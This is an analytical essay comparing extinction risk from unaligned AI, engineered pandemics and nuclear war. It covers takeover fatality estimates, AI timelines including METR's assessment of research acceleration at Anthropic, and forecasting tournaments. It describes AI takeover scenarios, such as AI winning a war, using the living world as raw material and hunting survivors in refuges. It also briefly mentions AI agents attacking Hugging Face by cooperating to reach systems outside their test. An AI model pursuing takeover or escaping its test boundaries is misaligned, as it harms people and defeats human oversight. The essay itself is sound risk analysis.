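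An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover by unaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. Most of that 25% comes from the side effects of factories and power plants expanding without limit. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take up less than a billionth of the resources eventually available to the AI, so even a very slight wish to keep humans alive might be enough to save them. Redwood Research thinks the AI would more likely than not have such a wish, perhaps because of its training.

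The notes describe themselves as low-effort and very speculative, and the estimate depends heavily on that slight wish. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little is at most 10% to 15%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back rather than passively let industry kill them. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

If an AI's industry could kill everyone as a side effect, extinction wouldn't require anyone to intend it. This is another point of disagreement with RAND's team, which held that extinction isn't plausible unless somebody is trying to cause it, and made that objective the first of its four requirements. RAND's claim is sound for an attack that has to track down people in hiding, but much weaker for an AI that already controls the land and energy everyone lives on.

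### Five ways AI could be involved

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possibilities by asking whether anyone intended to kill, and if so who. They give one fictional scenario for each answer:

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. |
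| States | Countries give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. A small violation sets off a chain of automatic responses that ends in global war. |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting a government releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff. |
| Individuals | People who want humanity to end rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds until the plan works. |
| AI itself | AI systems win a war with the help of human supporters, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the living world as raw material. |

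The five classes cover every case, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and Critch and Tsimerman place a scenario that fits several classes in the earliest one. Covering every case doesn't make any of the scenarios likely. But the classification does show that aligning AI with its owners' wishes would not be enough, because in the scenarios about institutions and individuals, the AI could be doing just what its owners want.

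Critch and Tsimerman also count the death of "almost all" humans, a wider category than extinction. Almost everyone dies in the scenario about states, and most people die in the one about institutions. If 0.01% of humanity survived either scenario, 800,000 people would still be alive. Only the scenario in which AI itself intends to kill describes anyone killing the last survivors.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and AI compared

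Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat extinction as the result of three failures. People fail to prevent a catastrophe, fail to stop it from becoming global, and then fail to survive it. If c, g and e are the probabilities of these failures, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

The last factor can matter more than the other two together. In an invented example, one danger has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, so its extinction risk is 1 in 5,000. A second danger has a 2% chance of becoming a global catastrophe and, if it does, a 25% chance of killing everyone, so its extinction risk is 1 in 200. The second danger is less likely to cause a global catastrophe but 25 times as likely to cause extinction.

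The three dangers differ in ways that affect e:

| | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cause pursue survivors? | No, once the fighting stops | Only by following contact between people | Possibly, if the AI has a reason to |
| Does it fade by itself? | Yes, mostly within about ten years | Usually, as it runs out of people to infect | Not if the AI can maintain itself |
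| Could survivors recover? | Probably, but with ruined cities and poor harvests at first | Probably, with buildings and farmland intact | Only if the AI fails, is defeated or allows it |

Nuclear war would threaten the last survivors mainly through its effects on their environment. Soot would eventually fall from the stratosphere, fallout becomes less dangerous with time, and Rodriguez expects the worst cooling to last between one and ten years. A group that could feed itself for that long could then return to ordinary farming. This assumes today's weapons. One reader of Rodriguez's analysis thinks most of the extinction risk from war lies in a future conflict with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Such a war would change the answer in the first row, even if no AI had goals of its own.

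A disease travels with people, so it can reach almost everywhere they go, especially if those infected stay well for a long time. An island that has closed its harbours could keep it out, but that protection would fail if the pathogen could also live in animals, soil or water, as mirror bacteria might. A disease can't deliberately pursue survivors, though an attacker could do so by releasing it in many places or more than once.

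Of the three dangers, only an unaligned AI could plan to find people in refuges. Scattered groups are protected because what kills one may miss the others, but a method that found one hidden village would probably find more. The AI would need both a reason to search and the machines to do it. If it still depended on power stations run by humans, it might destroy itself along with civilisation, leaving the survivors in much the same position as after a war or a pandemic.

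Humanity could fail to recover from any of these three dangers even if many people survived. After a war or a pandemic, survivors might never rebuild the abilities they had lost, and a later disaster that a modern society could have prevented might then kill them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open question. Under a lasting AI takeover, people might instead have plenty of food and knowledge but no power to decide their own future.

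## How soon each danger could arrive

A "short time scale" can mean that a danger will exist soon, that it would unfold quickly once it began, or that people have little time left to prevent it. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a large asteroid impact would do most of its damage quickly but is very unlikely to happen soon.

| | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Unaligned AI |
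|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the danger exists | None, since the weapons are ready to launch | Little or none for one that kills millions, unknown for one that could kill everyone | Perhaps a year, perhaps several decades |
| Time it takes to unfold | Under an hour for the first strikes, then up to ten years of cold and famine | Months or years | Unknown, from days to centuries |
| Time left to prevent it | No deadline for disarmament, but ten minutes or less to recognise a false alarm | Years to install defences, but perhaps only weeks to contain an outbreak | Until an AI exists that people cannot correct |

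Preventing nuclear war has no fixed deadline, because each peaceful year gives governments more time to reduce the danger. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people get only one try at aligning AI, all the preventive work must be finished before anyone builds a system that could overpower humanity. If reliable alignment needs ten more years of research and such a system arrives in three, the research will finish seven years too late, even if the disaster itself would take a century. This is why so much of the argument about AI concerns timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

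### What METR found at Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research would make every later milestone arrive sooner, so the most useful recent evidence on timing is about AI research itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small team from METR worked at Anthropic, studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

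Its main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

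METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

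Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It is also unclear how far results on well-specified tasks apply to messier ones. METR's tests of publicly available models also suggest that AI is rapidly getting better at AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

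### Anthropic's own threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold either by having a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or by making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

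The policy applies whether Anthropic has observed a doubling or only expects one, and the company made its decision "based on what we expect from future models". It did not say which models, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

A good reason to act on expectations is that benchmark results describe models whose developers did the research months earlier, so a company that waits for the results will notice an acceleration late. On 2 November Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that it had already noticed one late. In August it had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated that the company's private figures implied 1.97, only just below that limit. METR (2026) had also pointed out in May that Anthropic, in its previous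 risk report, overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research itself.

A prospectus is biased evidence, because companies list risks in it partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and rapid progress may also appeal to investors. Anthropic's announcement therefore adds little to METR's estimate of the present pace. It does show that Anthropic, which has the best information about its own next models, expects AI to speed up its research further.

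### From a faster pace to a date

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up human researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. With some simplified numbers, the argument runs like this:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software, but only the software part has sped up. If each normally supplies half of the progress, software must improve three times as fast to double the total.
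2. Better software depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments get no extra computing power, researchers must work 3², or nine, times as fast. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner at the higher speed, so sustaining it takes even more work.

Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported. If the gains keep compounding, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

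But the same arithmetic also shows why the gains might not compound. To reach four times the normal pace, software would have to improve seven times as fast and researchers would have to work 49 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Compounding depends on whether better AI can do that much extra work, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

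These forecasts depend on METR's. Lifland and colleagues name its report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and Cotra's calculation starts from the same doubling. If METR misread the evidence, both arguments would lose most of their support. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

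### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecast dates for human-level AI were getting earlier long before METR's report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, collected several of these forecasts. The table also includes an older expert survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), and a 2022 forecast reported by *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

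| Who made the forecast, and when | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, published in 2016 | AI does most jobs at least as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | AI outperforms people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI outperforms people at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus, 2020 | General AI, by the website's own criteria | About 2070 |
| Metaculus, January 2022 | General AI, by the website's own criteria | 2055 |
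| Metaculus, early 2026 | General AI, by the website's own criteria | About 2033 |

The 2047 figure comes from the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, but researchers answered it in 2023, too early to take any of METR's measurements into account. The date also depends on how the question is worded. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. Metaculus has to use checkable criteria, which probably makes its target easier to reach and its dates earlier.

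Past predictions about AI give reason to distrust all such dates. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Forecasters since then have tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast, though Sarma and colleagues note that the data for this are limited. The median Metaculus forecast no longer fits that pattern, since it fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026.

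Several recent forecasts turned out to be too slow:

- **Length of tasks.** METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or more than tenfold a year.
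- **Speed of research.** The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
- **Knowledge of virology.** AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test more than five years before the median forecaster expected.

The AI Futures Project's record shows that forecasters' confidence about AI timelines is a poor guide to their accuracy. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and were somewhat more confident in them. Yet even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than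 a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress in November by as much as METR's report implies. On this measure, AI progress is about five months ahead of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought far too fast.

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred, which is some reason to expect progress to outpace their forecasts again. But they have now made a large correction, mostly in response to one report about one company, and their next forecasts could be either too slow or too fast.

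### Why a new capability is not yet extinction

None of these dates is a forecast of extinction. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an AI capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it affects society. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began adopting electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Slow adoption would delay many effects of AI, but not necessarily those of an AI that had escaped human control.

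Even after overtaking human researchers, AI would have to take several more steps to cause extinction. It would have to become better than people at practical work such as strategy and engineering, have goals that conflict with human survival, gain control, learn to run without human maintainers and kill the last survivors. Forecasters often merge these steps into one date, although each could take years. Redwood Research's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after an AI takeover covers the following 300 years, so a takeover in 2030 might not cause extinction until the 2200s, or ever. An existential catastrophe could come much sooner, because a permanent loss of human control would count as one even if people survived.

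Evidence about timelines also changes the risk less than people may expect. Suppose someone thought there was a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and METR's report raises this to 80%. If their estimate of the chance that extinction would follow within the decade stays the same, the ten-year risk doubles. Someone who puts the chance of extinction following at 12.5% moves from a 5% risk to 10%, about the low end of Evan Hubinger's warning. Someone who puts it at 0.1%, the product of James Fodor's three later steps, moves from 0.04% to 0.08%. Their risk estimates still differ by a factor of 125, even though they agree on how likely superintelligence is within ten years.

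An earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, which could make the later steps more likely. Short timelines could therefore more than double the risk, but nobody has measured how much an extra year would improve safety.

The other two dangers show how long a capability can exist without leading to the disaster people fear. For well over half a century, the superpowers have had enough nuclear weapons to burn hundreds of cities, without a nuclear war. AI matched expert virologists on that test more than a year and a half ago, and no engineered pandemic has followed. The date a capability arrives is therefore a poor predictor of when people will die from it, though these gaps don't prove that the capabilities are safe.

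### The shape of the hazard curves

The yearly chance of nuclear war is roughly constant except during crises, when it rises sharply. For example, if nine quiet years each carry a 0.05% chance of war and one crisis year carries 2%, the average is about 0.25% a year, and the crisis year accounts for more than four-fifths of the decade's danger. Nobody can predict far in advance which years will bring a crisis, so a constant average is still a sensible long-range forecast.

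The hazard from engineered pandemics probably rises as more people gain access to the tools to engineer pathogens. If access doubled every 20 years and nothing else changed, the hazard would be four times as high after 40 years and 32 times after a century. Cleaner air and checks on DNA orders could slow or reverse this rise. A new technology could also raise the hazard suddenly, as mirror life might in 10 to 30 years.

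For unaligned AI, the risk curve has a single peak around the transition to superintelligence. The dangerous period might last only a year, but a forecaster who thinks it could begin at any time between 2027 and 2050 has to spread the risk over all those years, so the forecast curve is wider than the real one. If people lost control of AI gradually, the real curve would also be wide, with no obvious peak to serve as a warning.

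RAND (2024) examined the direction of six hazards in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which the US Congress had requested:

| Hazard | Expected change over the next decade |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Rising, with large uncertainties |
| Nuclear war | Rising |
| Severe pandemics, natural or synthetic | Rising |
| Sudden and severe climate change | Rising |
| Asteroid and comet impacts | Constant or falling |
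| Supervolcanoes | Constant or falling |

RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been increasing and will probably keep increasing, and it attributes the rising risks to human activity. This is consistent with the fact that the rates of natural dangers hardly change in a decade, while other dangers depend on what people build. Treating the risk of nuclear war as constant is therefore only an approximation, since growing arsenals and the end of New START could raise it.

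The assessment is mainly about catastrophes that would set back civilisation. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes the law behind it, which reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that end in human extinction. Whether a risk is rising or constant also doesn't show how large it is. A risk that doubles from one in a million to two in a million is still far smaller than a constant risk of one in a thousand.

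### Equal over a century, unequal over a decade

The three curves can imply very different near-term risks even when the total risk over the century is the same. In this invented example, each risk has a 5% chance of happening within 100 years. The steady risk stays constant, while the rising one increases at the start of each decade, doubling every 20 years. The bunched risk has 60% of its total hazard in the first decade, 30% in the second and 10% in the third.

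| Risk | Yearly chance in the first decade | Yearly chance in the tenth decade | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Rising | 0.007% | 0.16% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Bunched | 0.31% | 0% | 3.0% | 5% | 5% |

Over the next ten years, the bunched risk is almost six times the steady risk and about 44 times the rising risk. By the tenth decade, the bunched risk is gone, and the rising risk is three times as high per year as the steady one.

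The bunched risk is higher than the steady risk over the first decade only if the transition comes soon. If the transition were further away, so that only 10% of the hazard fell in the first decade, each risk would have a 0.5% chance of occurring within ten years. Two people can therefore agree that AI and nuclear war are equally dangerous over the century but disagree about which is more dangerous in the next ten years, because one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in 2050.

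## Whether the probabilities can be compared

To rank AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, we need probabilities that measure the same thing over the same period. Many of the figures people quote come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord gave these best guesses for the next hundred years:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
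|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

The four named causes add up to about 13.5%, and the rest of the 1 in 6 comes from dangers outside this table.

All of these figures include futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their prospects. In 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord said, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He thought an AI that went badly wrong might keep humans alive because it would find them interesting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the 2022 tournament, and Andrew Leigh's Treasury lecture both mistakenly call Ord's 1 in 6 a chance of extinction.

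Ord got his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two estimates. He put the chance that somebody builds an AI more intelligent than humanity this century at 50%, in line with surveys of AI experts and the public, and the chance that humanity would lose control of its future as a result at 20%. The 20% is mostly judgement. Ord's main evidence for it is that people working on alignment find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful.

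Ord added that a 2% risk from AI would not be very different from his estimate of 10%, and that people should do much the same things in either case. But at 2%, AI would rank below engineered pandemics. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are only meant to be the right order of magnitude. By that standard, the threefold gap between AI and pandemics means very little, though the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war does mean something.

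Ord's interviewers noticed that he gives higher estimates to risks with fewer precedents. He agreed that the connection was strong, because a new danger has no long record showing that it is rare. He thinks the sceptic's approach of starting near zero and asking for proof suits scientific debate but is a poor way to decide what to believe. If we might well build something more intelligent than us, he sees no reason to start by assuming that we will stay in control.

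The interviewers objected that we would then have to worry most about whatever we understand least. Ord accepted that we also need a specific reason to think something is dangerous. For AI, his reason is that humans control the planet because of their intelligence.

I think this is a good argument against starting near zero, but it doesn't justify 20%. Ord himself suggested starting anywhere between 5% and 95%, which would put the total risk between 2.5% and 47.5%. He also said that new evidence could change such uncertain estimates the most.

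In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord gave no new numbers, because his earlier ones were rounded and none had changed much. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and pandemic and AI risk had each changed in both directions. For AI, he thought competition between the largest technology companies had increased the danger, but governments had begun to take it seriously.

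The shift from game-playing programs to language models also had mixed effects on the risk. Language models were trained on so much human writing that they already had information about human values, and the remaining problem was getting them to act on those values. They were also not inherently agents, so Ord's original scenario did not directly apply to them. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents shows that this second point is much less reassuring now.

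### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. Participants first forecast alone. The superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. In the tournament, extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

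Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded persuasive written arguments and used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what the other participants will say. The participants who predicted others' answers best gave lower estimates of every risk. But reciprocal scoring measures how well people know the group's opinion, which may be wrong. Superforecasters also had an advantage because they belong to a small circle and often discuss forecasts with one another.

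Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it give these medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

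For each separate cause, the expert figure comes from specialists in that cause, so the three figures come from three different panels.

The superforecasters' probabilities of extinction from the three named causes add up to about 0.46%, less than half of their 1% total. Natural dangers can't account for the rest, because the superforecasters thought them even less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up exactly, but a gap this large suggests that people did not work out the total from its parts.

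The groups disagreed most about things that had never happened and agreed much more closely when they had a record of past events to consult. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens and biological risk experts gave 0.85%.

### Why four months of argument changed few minds

Participants could earn money by persuading one another, yet neither side changed its views much. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, this is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk of being proved wrong soon, than if they were carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not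 for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, said the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype. Other participants complained about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

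The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the results in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. The two groups came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and expected the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

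Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about when AI will become dangerous. They gave similar chances that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the worried group at 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. "Very bad" included extinction, as well as the loss of at least half the population with a large fall in wellbeing.

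The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR had concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. The Hugging Face attack does not meet that standard, although the agents did work together to reach systems outside their test.

### How the forecasts have scored since

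By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
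| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because all of them depended on AI improving quickly. If we treat them as a single result and use the average forecasts, the experts gave it about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios would raise this to about 65. The lower ratio still favours the experts, but the results test their views on AI progress, not extinction.

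Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose extinction forecasts deserve the most trust.

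The underestimate of AI progress has some bearing on the century forecasts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. The higher figures are the relevant ones for someone who now expects such AI by 2070. But the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so different views of AI progress explain only a small part of their disagreement.

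More results will arrive in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both figures look low compared with the AI Futures Project's current forecasts.

### What surveys of AI researchers add

The AI Impacts survey with the 5% median, published in January 2024, covered 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median was 10% on a second question, which was limited to extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second median should have been no higher than the first. The groups answering the two questions were not identical, but the difference also suggests that many researchers had no settled number in mind.

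The general public's estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public about extinction, the median was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds. The two versions also gave different examples. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities and so may be less easily swayed, but nobody has tested how much less. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, since most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%.

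The AI Impacts survey also predates the developments of 2025 and 2026. The newer University College London survey asked researchers only what worried them most, so it gives no probability of extinction.

### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health named 17 threats. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission judged that only two had "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons.

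For the other 15, the commission measured avoidable loss of health between 2025 and 2100 in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission modelled the best and worst plausible futures and took the difference. Obesity came first with 23.1 billion DALYs, about 46 times the toll of Covid. Because one person can suffer from several of these problems, adding the totals would count some losses twice.

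The commission had no comparable model for extinction. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission took its AI odds from the 2022 tournament, rounding the superforecasters' figure to 0.4% and giving the AI specialists' as 3%. The commission's odds therefore add no independent evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

The tournament had also included a question about extinction caused by AI in general. Malicious use is a narrower category, in which a person wants to kill and uses an AI that may be aligned with its user. Safeguards against such people would do little to stop an unaligned AI. People who cite the commission in support of Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore citing a warning about a different danger.

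How extinction compares with obesity depends on which people we count. Suppose each of the 8 billion people now alive would lose 40 healthy years if humanity went extinct. A 0.4% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of about 1.3 billion DALYs, and a 3% chance would mean 9.6 billion. Both are well below the figure for obesity. If we follow Parfit and also count the people who would never be born, extinction ranks as the greater loss.

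The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life because it was too early to quantify the danger. A threat it left out may therefore be either negligible or unmeasured.

### Different events and different periods

Ord's 10% for AI is more than three times the tournament experts' 3%, but part of that gap exists because his figure includes catastrophes short of extinction. Redwood Research estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of ending in extinction. If the same share applied to Ord's AI catastrophes, his figure for extinction would be 2.5%, slightly lower than the experts'.

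The superforecasters' own ranking also depends on the outcome. For a catastrophe by 2100, they put nuclear war first at 4%, with AI at 2.13%. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe was much more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one. Dividing each cause's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance of one in six for AI and one in 54 for nuclear war.

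Different periods can distort a comparison even more. The difference between Ord's century and the tournament's 78 years hardly matters, because a 10% risk spread evenly over 100 years is still 7.9% over 78. But Anderson says Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is over three times as high as the AI experts' 3% by 2100. At constant rates, Hubinger's yearly risk would be about 27 times theirs.

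### When one disaster has two causes

If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, we could count the deaths under AI or under pandemics, and this choice can decide the ranking. In an invented example, AI alone carries a 3% risk, engineered pathogens alone carry 4%, and pathogens made with AI's help carry another 2%:

| How we count pathogens made with AI | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
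| Under AI | 5% | 4% |
| Under pandemics | 3% | 6% |
| Under both | 5% | 6% |

The total risk is 9% in every row, although the individual risks in the last row add up to 11%. The Lancet Commission counted biological weapons made with AI as an AI risk, while a biosecurity expert might well count them under pandemics. Similarly, a nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system could be counted under either AI or nuclear war.

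Ord calls something that makes other catastrophes more likely a risk factor. He suggests asking how much the total risk would fall if one factor disappeared. When factors overlap, these reductions can add up to more than the total risk, as in the last row, but each is still meaningful on its own.

War ranks much higher under this method. Ord guessed in 2020 that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut the century's total existential risk by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, which is about 17 times his direct estimate for nuclear war and half his estimate for engineered pandemics. This is another rough guess, and it covers more than nuclear war, but it shows that a table of direct causes can leave out much of the danger from war.

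### Who gave the estimates and who can check them

The organisers chose many of the tournament's experts because they had studied catastrophic risks, and people who expect disaster are more likely to study it. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, and the most committed may have made up a larger share of those who stayed.

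The superforecasters were also a selected group. They had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, often about politics and economics, where the past is usually a good guide. That may have made them too slow to expect something new. In the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus, which has a good record of its own, put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. But Metaculus users may also be unusually interested in existential risk.

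These sources also influenced one another. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, including Ord's 1 in 10, and four were exactly 5%. Some participants admitted adapting earlier models. The Lancet Commission then used the tournament's results, so agreement among the three is much weaker evidence than it looks.

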